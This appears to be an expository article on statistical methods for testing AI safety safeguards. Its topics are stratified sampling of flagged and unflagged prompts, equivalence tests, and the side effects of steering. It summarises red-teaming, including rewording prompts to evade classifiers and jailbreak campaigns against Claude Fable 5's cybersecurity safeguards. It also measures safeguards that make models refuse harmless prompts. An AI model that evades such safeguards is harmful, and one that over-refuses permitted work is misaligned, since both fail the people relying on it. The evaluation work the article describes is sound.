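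Neyman allocation also requires knowing p for each group before the test. A tester can use last month's figures or grade a small pilot sample, but a pilot of 1,000 unflagged prompts will probably contain no harmful ones. The estimate of p would then be zero, and the formula would give the entire remaining budget to the flagged group, so it is safer to assume a small rate above zero.

### Splitting the unflagged group by score

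Most classifiers produce a score before a flag, and a tester can use the score to look for missed prompts where they are most likely to be. Webber notes that dividing a group into smaller ones improves the estimate if the share of relevant items differs between them. Here the smaller groups are score bands, each with its own sampling rate and weight.

In the invented service, suppose that 300 of the 500 missed prompts are among the 10,000 unflagged prompts with the highest scores:

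| Score band | Prompts | Missed prompts | Graded | Weight | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 300 | 1,400 | 7.1 | 42 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 150 | 3,000 | 30 | 5 |
| Low | 890,000 | 50 | 5,600 | 159 | 0.3 |

The tester still grades 10,000 unflagged prompts, divided among the score bands by Neyman allocation, but now expects to find about 47 missed prompts instead of five. The standard error of the estimated number of missed prompts falls from 221 to 118. Without score bands, the tester would need to grade about 34,000 prompts to get the same standard error.

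The bands don't bias the estimate even if the scores are poor, because the tester samples every band at random and weights the results. But poor scores make the estimate less precise. If 400 of the missed prompts were in the low band, perhaps because users had disguised them well, the standard error would be about 255, which is larger than it would be without bands.

The low band also limits how much the tester can conclude. A sample of 5,600 prompts from it will contain no missed prompts 73% of the time, and by the rule of three, that result is consistent with up to about 480 missed prompts in the band. A band where the sample contains no missed prompts adds nothing to the calculated standard error, which would then be misleadingly small, so the tester should use Webber's simulation or an exact method.

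In a two-stage safeguard like the one for Claude Fable 5, the prompts that the first classifier escalates and the second clears are an obvious band to sample separately. These prompts alone would misrepresent unflagged traffic, but testers can safely sample them heavily if they also sample the rest and weight each band by its share of that traffic.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem in American lawsuits, where each side has to give the other its relevant documents. With hundreds of thousands of emails to sort, they use search terms or a classifier to select documents for review. They call the discarded documents the null set. In an elusion test, someone reviews a random sample of the null set to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of the null set that is relevant. It corresponds to the share of unflagged prompts that are harmful.

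The law firm Sidley quotes a court-appointed special master who put the typical sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents, based on 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. In a dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL, the null set had 590,706 documents. Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, according to the decision published by FindLaw.

Two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 is an elusion rate of less than 0.1%. But each document in the sample represents 246 others, so the estimate is about 490 missed documents, with a 95% range of 60 to 1,780. A 2% margin of error would be almost 12,000 documents, so it is a poor guide to sample size when relevant documents are this rare.

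Elusion alone doesn't determine recall, because missing 490 relevant documents is a small loss if the search found 50,000 and a large one if it found 200. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, an article from an association of legal document specialists, shows how to estimate recall from elusion and the number of relevant documents found. In its example, a review of 1,078 discarded documents finds three relevant ones. This implies that the search missed 60 to 810 relevant documents and, given how many it found, that its recall was 83% to 99%.

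That calculation requires an accurate count of the relevant documents the search found. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing only discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already coded. The error can be large for an AI safeguard because most flags may be false alarms. If a tester of the invented service counted all 10,000 flagged prompts as harmful and estimated that the safeguard missed another 495, recall would seem to be 95%.

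Some lawyers use a pass-or-fail version called accept-on-zero, in which the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm calculates how large the sample has to be for a search with less than 70% recall to pass no more than 2.5% of the time. The invented service would have to sample about 4,900 unflagged prompts. But good searches usually fail too. The service's classifier, with 80% recall, would pass only about 9% of the time, and even a classifier with 94% recall would pass only about half the time.

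Dimm prefers to sample from all documents and stop early if the result is clear. To test for a recall of about 75%, reviewers first look at 25 randomly chosen relevant documents. They accept the search if it found at least 24 of them, reject it if it found 14 or fewer, and otherwise continue to 50, 100, 200 and 400. The limits at each stage keep the risk of a wrong decision to 2.5% if the true recall is below 70% or above 80%. With a true recall of 80%, reviewers need about 183 relevant documents on average, instead of 400. In the invented service, where only one prompt in 400 is harmful, reviewers would still have to grade about 73,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 183 harmful ones.

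### Testing whether the effect differs between the groups

A stratified test can also compare the safeguard's effects on the two groups. The difference between those effects, Δ_F − Δ_U, is the interaction contrast. Its standard error is

SE = √(SE_F² + SE_U²)

where SE_F and SE_U are the standard errors of the two effects. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, divide the difference by this standard error to test whether it could be due to chance.

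Suppose the invented service adds a standing instruction telling the model to be careful, and a tester wants to know whether the instruction makes poor answers more common. The tester grades 400 flagged and 400 unflagged prompts with the instruction, and a different 400 of each without it. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true value is zero.

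| | Poor answers, instruction off | Poor answers, instruction on | Effect | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 of 400 | 60 of 400 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points | 0.03 |
| Unflagged | 40 of 400 | 54 of 400 | 3.5 points | 2.3 points | 0.12 |
| Difference | | | 1.5 points | 3.3 points | 0.65 |

The effect is significant among flagged prompts but not among unflagged ones, which doesn't show that the instruction only affects flagged prompts. The two effects are similar, and the 1.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Assuming that unflagged prompts are unaffected could be a serious mistake, because if both estimates were correct, the instruction would spoil 34,650 answers to unflagged prompts and only 500 to flagged ones.

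In an example from Altman and Bland, trials of hormone replacement therapy found 33% fewer fractures in younger women (p = 0.03) and 12% fewer in older women (p = 0.22). The p-value for the difference between the groups is 0.2, so there is no good evidence that the effect depends on age, even though only the result for younger women is statistically significant. Altman and Bland note that this comparison requires the two estimates to come from different people. Similarly, a tester should compare flagged prompts with unflagged ones, not with all prompts, which include the flagged ones.

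Differences between effects are hard to detect because the errors of both estimates add up. If the two effects are equally noisy, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either one. Compared with testing one group alone, the tester needs twice as many inputs in each group, or four times as many in total, to detect a difference as large as the effect in one group. If the difference is half as large, the tester needs 16 times as many in total.

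In the example, about 680 flagged prompts per arm would be enough to detect a 5-point effect with 80% power. Detecting a 1.5-point difference between flagged and unflagged prompts would take about 14,800 prompts per arm from each group, but the service has only 10,000 flagged prompts.

A stratified sample is still much better than a random one for this comparison. If the tester had drawn 800 prompts per arm from all traffic, only about eight in each arm would have been flagged, and the standard error of the difference would have been about 17 points instead of 3.3. An equal split is close to ideal here, although it was the worst stratified split for estimating recall.

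The answer can also depend on whether the tester compares percentage points or ratios. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) gives an example in which a risk factor adds five percentage points of risk in each of two groups. This doubles the risk in one group but raises it by only a third in the other, which had a higher risk to begin with.

This matters for safeguards because harmful answers are much more common in the flagged group. An instruction that halved the rate of harmful answers everywhere would lower it from 10% to 5% among flagged prompts and from 0.025% to 0.013% among unflagged ones. The ratios are the same, but the first reduction is about 400 times the second in percentage points. A tester should compare ratios to learn whether the instruction works equally well in both groups, and percentage points to learn where it prevents more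 harmful answers. As with the margin, the tester should choose the measure before seeing the results.

### What medical trials suggest about including both groups

Cancer researchers have long debated whether to include patients who test negative for a biomarker. The targeted trials described earlier, also called enrichment trials, leave these patients out. A biomarker-stratified trial enrolls both positive and negative patients, assigns treatments at random within each group, and uses the biomarker only in the analysis. *Randomized Clinical Trials With Biomarkers* (Freidlin, McShane and Korn, 2010) compares these and other designs, and concludes in its abstract that researchers should use the stratified design "in most settings" to assess rigorously how useful a biomarker is.

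An enrichment trial, which enrolls only biomarker-positive patients, can't show whether the biomarker is needed. If the drug helps everyone, the trial will still succeed, and doctors may withhold the drug from negative patients who would have benefited.

Polley, Korn and Freidlin (2019), in *Phase III Precision Medicine Clinical Trial Designs*, still favor enrichment when there is compelling evidence that only positive patients benefit. *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* adds ethical concerns about giving the other patients a drug that probably won't help them. Finding positive patients can take a lot of screening. In one trial of the melanoma drug vemurafenib, researchers screened 2,107 patients to enroll 675 with the right mutation.

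If it is plausible that biomarker-negative patients also benefit, Polley and colleagues recommend a stratified trial large enough to test both groups. Such a trial is slow when the biomarker is rare. In their example, a trial that enrolls 30 patients a month, 10% of whom test positive, would need 50 months to find 150 positive patients. They suggest setting a separate target for each group and no longer enrolling negative patients once that group reaches its target. This is the medical equivalent of sampling flagged and unflagged inputs at different rates.

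They warn against the common compromise of testing the drug on positive patients and on all patients together, but never on negative patients alone. A large benefit in the positive group can make the overall result significant even if the drug does nothing for anyone else. In their calculations for a drug that helps only positive patients, this design leads to a wrong recommendation for negative patients 69% of the time when half of all patients test positive, and 40% of the time when a quarter do.

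The invented service's fallback could cause the same mistake, because it reduces harmful answers among flagged prompts and overall but has no effect on unflagged prompts. Anyone who claims that a safeguard works on unflagged inputs needs a result from those inputs alone.

Testing both groups raises the risk of a false positive. If each test has a 5% risk, the risk of at least one false positive is almost 10%. To limit this, Polley and colleagues describe testing the positive group first, and the negative group only if the first result is significant. A trial of the colon cancer drug panitumumab used this approach, starting with patients whose tumors had no mutation in the KRAS gene. This order makes sense if the drug is unlikely to help the second group without helping the first.

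Testing flagged inputs first is often equally sensible when looking for a safeguard's benefits. It is a bad order when looking for side effects, because refusal training might worsen answers to ordinary questions without changing how the model responds to flagged ones. A tester who stopped after finding no effect on flagged inputs would miss this damage. The alternative is to divide the 5% between the two tests in advance, for example 2.5% to each.

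Leaving out one group is harder to justify for AI safeguards than for drugs, because replaying recorded prompts doesn't expose anyone to a bad answer. Leaving out the unflagged group can make sense for an external gate, but a test of refusal training should include both groups.

The medical comparison is limited because harmful answers to unflagged prompts are extremely rare, while patients who test negative for a biomarker still relapse often enough for a trial to measure whether a drug helps them. If a safeguard halved the rate of these harmful answers in the invented service, detecting the reduction would take about 186,000 unflagged prompts per arm. A stratified test can detect a moderate increase in wrongful refusals among unflagged prompts with a few thousand graded answers. But to learn whether a safeguard also stops harmful requests that the flag misses, a tester needs a collection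 of such requests.

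## Showing that unflagged inputs are left unchanged

A few thousand prompts are enough to detect a large rise in wrongful refusals, but ruling out any rise worth worrying about takes many more. Suppose a tester adds a standing instruction to the invented service. The model refuses 10 of 1,000 harmless unflagged prompts without the instruction and 14 of another 1,000 with it. The p-value is about 0.4, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the true increase could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percentage points, or about 11,900 more refusals across the 989,500 harmless unflagged prompts.

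Treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference is a common mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. This mistake also makes equivalence easier to claim with a weaker test, since, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, nothing is detectable if the evaluation is small enough.

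### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the safeguard changes the outcome by at least a chosen margin, which the data then have to rule out. The margin can't be zero because, as *Through the looking glass* notes, showing exact equivalence would take an infinite sample.

The standard method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. Call the margin m, the observed change d and its standard error SE. After fixing m, the tester checks two conditions:

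(d + m) / SE > 1.645  and  (d − m) / SE < −1.645

The condition on the left rules out a fall of m or more, and the one on the right rules out a rise of m or more. Each has a 5% risk of error, and the tester declares equivalence only if both hold. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% outside it, one below and the other above.

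Here are four possible results for the standing instruction, with a margin of 0.2 percentage points and a refusal rate of 1% without it:

| Prompts per arm | Observed change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.40 points | −0.40 to +1.20 | No | Not shown |
| 50,000 | +0.02 points | −0.08 to +0.12 | No | Yes |
| 400,000 | +0.10 points | +0.06 to +0.14 | Yes | Yes |
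| 50,000 | +0.40 points | +0.29 to +0.51 | Yes | No |

An ordinary test gives the same result for the top two rows, although only the row with 50,000 prompts is evidence that the instruction is harmless. In the third row, the instruction almost certainly causes some refusals, but fewer than the tester agreed to tolerate.

All of these combinations can occur in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work into steps, change its results on safety benchmarks. With a margin of 2 percentage points, only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the ReAct scaffold changed the result by −0.21 points (90% interval −0.72 to +0.31), while a multi-agent scaffold changed it by −7.55 points. Across all benchmarks, ReAct's effect was statistically significant but within the margin.

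A verdict of "equivalent" means only that any difference is likely to be smaller than the chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and found that 12 models did equally well in both languages, even though four of them had significant differences of up to 4.8 points. That margin suited the puzzles' broad difficulty levels, but it would be far too wide for a refusal rate of 1%. It helps to convert the margin into a number of people affected. In the invented service, even a margin of 0.2 points would allow 1,979 more refusals.

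Another weakness of equivalence tests is that careless measurement makes the arms look alike. If a grader notices only half of all refusals, a true rise of 0.3 points looks like 0.15. A tester can check for this by adding a third arm with an instruction known to be too cautious. If the test doesn't detect the extra refusals in that arm, its result for the real instruction can't be trusted.

### How many prompts it takes to rule out a rise

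A fall in wrongful refusals would be welcome, so the tester only needs to rule out a rise. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants.

Suppose the refusal rate is 1% and the tester wants to show that it has risen by less than 0.2 points. If the instruction truly has no effect, an 80% chance of showing this requires

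n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 30,600

or about 31,000 prompts per arm. Detecting a doubling of the rate from 1% to 2% took only 2,300, mainly because that change is five times the margin. Ruling out a fall of 0.2 points as well would take about 42,400 prompts per arm.

These figures assume that the true change is zero. If the instruction raised the refusal rate by 0.1 points, still within the margin, the tester would have to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2 points and would need about 128,000 prompts per arm. A safeguard with a small but acceptable side effect will therefore often fail a test sized for zero change.

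Running the same prompts in both arms can reduce the number a great deal. If the model refuses a prompt in both arms, that refusal cancels out, so only prompts that it refuses in exactly one arm add noise. Call their share D. The formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / 0.002²

| Share of refusals that recur on the same prompt in the other arm | D | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as expected by chance | 1.98% | 30,600 |
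| 50% | 1.0% | 15,500 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 6,200 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 3,100 |

The tester can estimate D by running a few thousand prompts twice with the instruction off and counting how often the outcome changes. *NOLLI* and *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) both ran equivalence tests with and without this kind of matching, and each reached the same conclusions either way. Matching matters most when a test is barely large enough.

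### The complement check

If a safeguard is meant to act only on flagged inputs, the tester can compare the two arms on the unflagged inputs. Deng and Hu call this trigger-complement analysis. If the safeguard leaves these inputs unchanged, the arms should differ on them only by chance.

They ran the check on three experiments in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and got p-values of 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55. They accepted that the features had no effect on untriggered sessions, citing Occam's razor, though they concede in a footnote that such a test can never prove this. The p-values aren't enough to establish equivalence by the standards of equivalence testing. Each experiment included 28 to 40 million users, so the data could probably have ruled out quite small effects, but only a confidence interval would show how small.

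A difference larger than chance can explain points to a fault in one of three places:

- **The flag.** If the classifier reads answers, it may have flagged an exchange in one arm but not in the other.
- **The logging.** Suppose the program records a flag only after the fallback model has answered. Whenever that model times out, the log shows an unflagged prompt with no answer. The tester can look for this by reading the unflagged prompts whose outcomes differ.
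- **The assumption.** The flags and the log may be correct, and the safeguard may be affecting unflagged inputs after all.

A tester should run this check before using unflagged inputs to remove noise from the estimated effect, as in Deng and Hu's method described earlier. If the safeguard affects those inputs, the correction will subtract part of the real effect.

For an external gate, comparing what the program sends to the model is a better check than comparing answers. A script can check all 990,000 unflagged prompts to confirm that the model version, the instructions and the conversation history are the same in both arms. This needs no grader, and random variation in the answers doesn't affect it.

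### How a flag can affect later inputs

Carry-over occurs when a safeguard's response to one input changes how the system handles later ones. The simplest case is a switch of model that persists. In the Claude apps, for example, the fallback model keeps answering after a flag. Suppose the invented service's prompts came in conversations, and three unflagged messages followed each of the 10,000 flagged ones. The weaker model would then also answer 30,000 unflagged messages. If it gave poor answers 20% of the time and the usual model did so 10% of the time, the switch would add 3,000 poor answers to unflagged messages and 1,000 to flagged ones.

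**Restrictions on an account** can affect unflagged inputs long after the flagged ones. If a service suspends accounts after several flags, it also stops answering their harmless requests. A replay of recorded prompts can't reveal this, because it ignores which account sent them. The tester has to assign whole accounts to the two arms, but can leave the fallback on for everyone and vary only the suspensions. The tester should then compare the number of harmless requests answered per account. The refusal rate among requests that got a response would look normal, because it leaves out the requests of suspended users.

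Added instructions left in the context are harder to notice. If the program adds a warning to a flagged message and keeps it in the conversation history, the warning is part of the model's input for every later answer. A tester can replay the next unflagged message with and without the old warning in the history and compare the answers. The fallback model's answer also stays in the history, so it can influence the main model even if the service switches back immediately.

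To distinguish carry-over from other faults, the tester can split each conversation at its first flag. A safeguard that acts only after a flag can't affect the messages before it, or conversations with no flags. A difference in those messages suggests a fault in the flag or the logging, while a difference that appears only after the first flag suggests carry-over. The comparison should include every message after the first flag.

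### Safeguards inside the model

Refusal training and steering vectors can change the computation behind every answer, so there is no unchanged path to inspect. Measuring other behaviors is the only way to find out whether such a safeguard changes the intended behavior and little else.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for 67 behaviors, such as refusing, being concise and admitting uncertainty. They steered three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters toward one behavior at a time by changing the activations h in one layer to

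h′ = h + α n v

where v is the direction associated with the behavior, n adjusts for the usual size of activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. They used 96 prompts, from coding tasks to borderline-harmful requests, and generated 20 answers to each at five strengths. Another model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4.

Steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full usable range of strengths, so weaker steering would probably cause smaller side effects. As a control, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the chosen directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

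Ong and colleagues entered a zero wherever an effect wasn't significant, which was the case for half to two-thirds of the pairs. But their design couldn't detect effects smaller than about 0.10 points, so these zeros don't show that the behaviors were unaffected. They also found that a steering direction's mathematical similarity to the model's refusal direction didn't predict its measured effect on refusals. Some developers rely on this similarity, assuming that steering won't affect refusals if the two directions are dissimilar.

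### Do sparse features keep the change local?

Developers hope to avoid side effects by steering with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that translate a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic or behavior, so changing a few of them might affect little else.

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares this method with ordinary "dense" steering, mainly on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Most of the experiments weakened refusals instead of strengthening them, and measured how much harmful compliance each method produced for the same amount of change to the activations. They used six sets of 160 harmful prompts that the model normally refused. With a change of about 20% of the activations' size, sparse steering produced 10.4 percentage points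 more harmful answers than dense steering, so it seemed more precise.

But the apparent precision came from an unfair comparison, because the dense method spread its change over all layers while the sparse one changed only a single layer. When Luo and colleagues confined dense steering to that layer too, sparse steering produced 5.8 points fewer harmful answers.

They then used three of the sets to strengthen refusals, as a safeguard would. The results below are for a change of 30%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

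| | Harmful requests answered | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.8% | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| Dense steering | 29.1% | 67.5% | 68.2% |
| Sparse steering | 11.7% | 39.8% | 58.2% |

In this model, sparse steering prevented more harmful answers than dense steering but did much more damage, although it is supposedly the more local method. Comparing them at the same level of safety is fairer. When harmful compliance was reduced to 30%, dense steering lowered the GSM8K score by about 3 points and sparse steering lowered it by about 19, so sparse steering was the worse safeguard.

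### Counting changed answers

A safeguard can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a "collateral effect", the share of 100 multiple-choice questions on which the steered model picks a different option from the original model. Seventy of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 30 came from GPQA, a science test.

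The REINS method uses sparse features to suppress harmful answers and encourage refusals. On Qwen3.5-4B-Base, it cut the rate of harmful answers to disguised harmful requests from 90.3% to 26.3%, with a collateral effect of 26.4%. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base, accuracy barely moved, from 27.1% to 27.5% on MMLU-Pro and from 26.7% to 26.5% on GPQA, yet 41.3% of the answers changed. Accuracy can stay the same while 41% of answers change if, for example, out of 100 answers, 10 right ones become wrong, 10 wrong ones become right, and 21 change from one wrong option to another.

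As a control, Ding and colleagues switched off random features, which changed only 1% of answers on the larger model and 3% on the smaller one. Most of the collateral effect therefore came from the features that REINS selected. But this test doesn't predict the effect on ordinary traffic, because REINS chooses some of its features separately for each prompt, and the researchers applied the features chosen for harmful prompts to the 100 questions. In real use, REINS would choose different features for a harmless question.

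A version of the method called REINS-Gate adds a flag, steering the model only if the prompt's activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. The collateral effect fell sharply, to 0.1% on the larger model and 1.6% on the smaller one, while harmful answers fell almost as much as without the flag. On the larger model, the flag caught 99.3% of the harmful test prompts. These came from the same artificial collection as the prompts used to set the flag, so it could catch a much smaller share of real attacks.

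The collateral effect is a good measure for multiple-choice questions because the original model's choice is a fixed reference. For written answers, the tester can compare outcomes such as refusal or correctness instead of wording, and run the original model twice to see how often these outcomes change by chance.

### Why a few capability benchmarks aren't enough

Developers often report that a safeguard barely changes scores on one or two well-known benchmarks. In the experiments above, such scores missed serious damage:

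| Change to the model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues switched off 1,600 random features | MMLU: 69.2% → 68.1% | GSM8K: 70.0% → 38.3% |
| Ding and colleagues used an older sparse method, Refusal-SAE | MMLU-Pro: 50.0% → 48.0% | MT-Bench: 7.25 → 3.06 out of 10 |
| Ding and colleagues used REINS on every prompt | MMLU-Pro: 50.0% → 45.4% | Refusals of harmless prompts: 3.7% → 22.3% |

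MT-Bench tests open-ended conversation. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by producing a single letter, even if it can no longer write a page of coherent text or work through a series of calculations. Checking refusals as well wouldn't have revealed the damage in the top row, because the random features raised refusals of harmless prompts only from 0.7% to 1.4%.

Benchmarks also rarely include the harmless prompts that a safeguard is most likely to affect. For the refusal rates in the bottom row, Ding and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, they paired a request for help laundering money through a crowdfunding campaign with one about marketing such a campaign honestly. REINS refused 67 of 300 harmless prompts, while the original model refused 11. Prompts like these expose side effects well, but they don't show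 how common those effects are in ordinary traffic.

With the flag added, the model refused 14 of the 300, which Ding and colleagues describe as close to the original. But if we treat the two counts as independent, the 90% interval for the change runs from −1.7 to +3.7 percentage points. That rules out a rise as large as the one seen without the flag, but it isn't evidence that refusals rose by less than 0.2 points.

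Testing more outcomes also requires larger samples. Suppose a tester sets margins for five outcomes and calls the safeguard harmless only if it passes all five tests. The risk of a false claim stays at 5% or less, because the safeguard has to pass every test. But if a harmless safeguard has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 56,000 prompts per arm in the refusal example, up from 31,000.

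## Searching for harmful inputs that the flag misses

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording a request until the flag misses it. A random sample of the prompts a service has already received can't include wordings that person hasn't tried yet.

Suppose one user of the invented service finds a wording that the flag always misses and posts it online. The next month, 1,000 of the 2,000 harmful prompts that the flag would otherwise have caught use that wording. Missed prompts rise from 500 to 1,500, recall falls from 80% to 40%, and harmful answers rise from 290 to 770. The classifier hasn't changed, and a grader who had read all of last month's million prompts couldn't have predicted this.

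Random traffic is still the best guide to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next answer, and used the results to predict misbehavior after release. When the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual content, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and the predictions apply only to the kind of traffic sampled.

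In a directed search, testers look for harmful prompts that the flag misses. Like any test on an adversarial set, this can show that misses exist and roughly how hard they are to find, but not how common they are in traffic. If experts write 200 harmful prompts and the flag misses 60, 30% is the miss rate for the prompts those experts chose to write. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) makes the same point about automated red teaming, which shows where and how a model fails but not how likely the failure is.

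### Building the search

Testers can start with kinds of prompts that the classifier didn't train on. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They varied the wording, language and format of the training requests, but kept some kinds of variation for the test. Holding out whole topics, languages or formats is important because if testers hold out random prompts, the training data will contain near-copies of them.

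Cunningham and colleagues also tested on 2,500 prompts from red-teamers who had been attacking other models and knew nothing about these classifiers. The researchers warn that their results may not hold against someone who attacks the classifiers directly. The set includes only prompts whose answers another classifier had flagged as harmful, so it excludes any prompt whose harmful answer that classifier missed.

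Another approach is to have people rewrite harmful requests that the flag catches so that they look innocent. The tester then has to run each version with the safeguard off to see whether the answer would still help an attacker. If the rewriting made the request so vague that the answer is useless, leaving it unflagged isn't much of a failure. The test should also include harmless prompts in the same style, because a classifier that flags everything would catch every rewritten request.

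Experts who didn't build the classifier may think of harmful inputs its developers didn't. Before they start, the tester should set their hours, their tools, their access to the system and what counts as success. Otherwise, a company can stop the search while the results still look good, or a critic can continue it until the safeguard fails. The experts should record every attempt, including the failed ones, and the time of the first success.

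A second classifier can find harmful inputs in the unflagged group if its weaknesses differ from the first one's. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 classifiers and found large differences in what they miss. EthicalEye caught 89.5% of harassment but only 18.6% of violent content, while MD-Judge caught 57.2% of harassment and 98.9% of violent content. Qwen Guard had the best overall recall and caught every prompt in one collection of harmful requests, but it missed 70 of the 154 in another. WildGuard caught all 154, so running it on the prompts Qwen Guard left unflagged would have found all 70.

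Suppose a second classifier, run on the unflagged prompts in the invented service, catches half of the 500 harmful ones and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones. It marks about 10,100 prompts, of which one in 41 is harmful, compared with one in 1,980 of all unflagged prompts. A random sample of 1,000 marked prompts should contain about 25 harmful ones.

A valid estimate of the total number of misses needs a random sample of the prompts that neither classifier flagged, in addition to these finds, because the missed prompts are probably harder for both classifiers. If the second classifier also flags 80% of the 2,000 harmful prompts that the original flag caught, a tester who assumes that it found 80% of the missed ones too would estimate 250 / 0.8, or about 310 misses, instead of 500.

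### How many prompts the search needs

Measuring recall on an unfamiliar kind of prompt takes far fewer prompts than testing on traffic, because every prompt in the set is harmful. The table uses the usual 95% range and 80% power.

| Aim | Harmful prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a recall near 50% to within 10 points | 96 |
| Measure a recall near 50% to within 5 points | 385 |
| Detect a fall from 80% on familiar prompts to 60% on unfamiliar ones | About 80 of each kind |
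| Detect a fall from 80% to 70% | About 290 of each kind |

These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent, but rewritten versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If 290 prompts consist of ten versions of each of 29 requests, and the correlation between versions is 0.3, they give as much information as about 78 independent prompts. Writing more requests therefore helps more than writing more versions of each. The tester should also report results separately for each topic, language and format, since good results on most of them can hide a complete failure on one.

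### Recall on unfamiliar prompts

Classifiers can be much less accurate on new prompts than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

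These percentages measure accuracy, which also counts harmless prompts that a classifier correctly does not flag. But only ten of the new prompts were harmless, so Qwen3Guard's recall on the 135 harmful ones must have been between 29% and 36%. Its recall on the public prompts works out to about 90%, so recall fell about as much as accuracy did.

Granite's small fall doesn't make it a good classifier. Across all the prompts, it correctly classified 49.9% of the harmful ones and 65.7% of the harmless ones. A classifier that guessed at random would show no fall. A tester should look at recall on the new prompts together with the false alarms, rather than at the size of the fall.

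It is also unclear how much of Qwen3Guard's fall came from unfamiliarity. The new prompts presented requests in plausible professional settings, while many of the public ones were blunt, so the new ones may simply have been harder. Some labels are debatable too. One example comes from a supposed vendor who asks how to access a company's vendor database, and a reasonable grader could call that harmless. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that the classifiers had trained on the public prompts. Testing new blunt prompts as well as new disguised ones would help to separate the two explanations. (The paper's counts of harmless prompts also don't add up, with 610 listed by source but 510 in the total.)

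### Attacks on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's system card describes several searches for ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The company chose attack tasks that its models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill. Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself. The public bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws, and most of the outside companies tested Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

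| Testers | Effort | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single cyberattack questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for particular tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another technique | A way to exploit a flaw in Firefox, jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, none universal |
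| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | Nothing |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |

The hours in this table aren't directly comparable. Participants in the public bounty made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds, so most of them probably weren't developing elaborate attacks. They also couldn't automate their attacks through the developers' interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The institute's experts made much faster progress, but they hadn't reliably completed a long attack from start to finish when Anthropic released the model.

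Testers need to look for new attacks as well as try known ones, because a safeguard that stops the known ones may still miss others. Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and reported that the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. This result is compatible with the institute's, because the institute's experts developed their own jailbreak.

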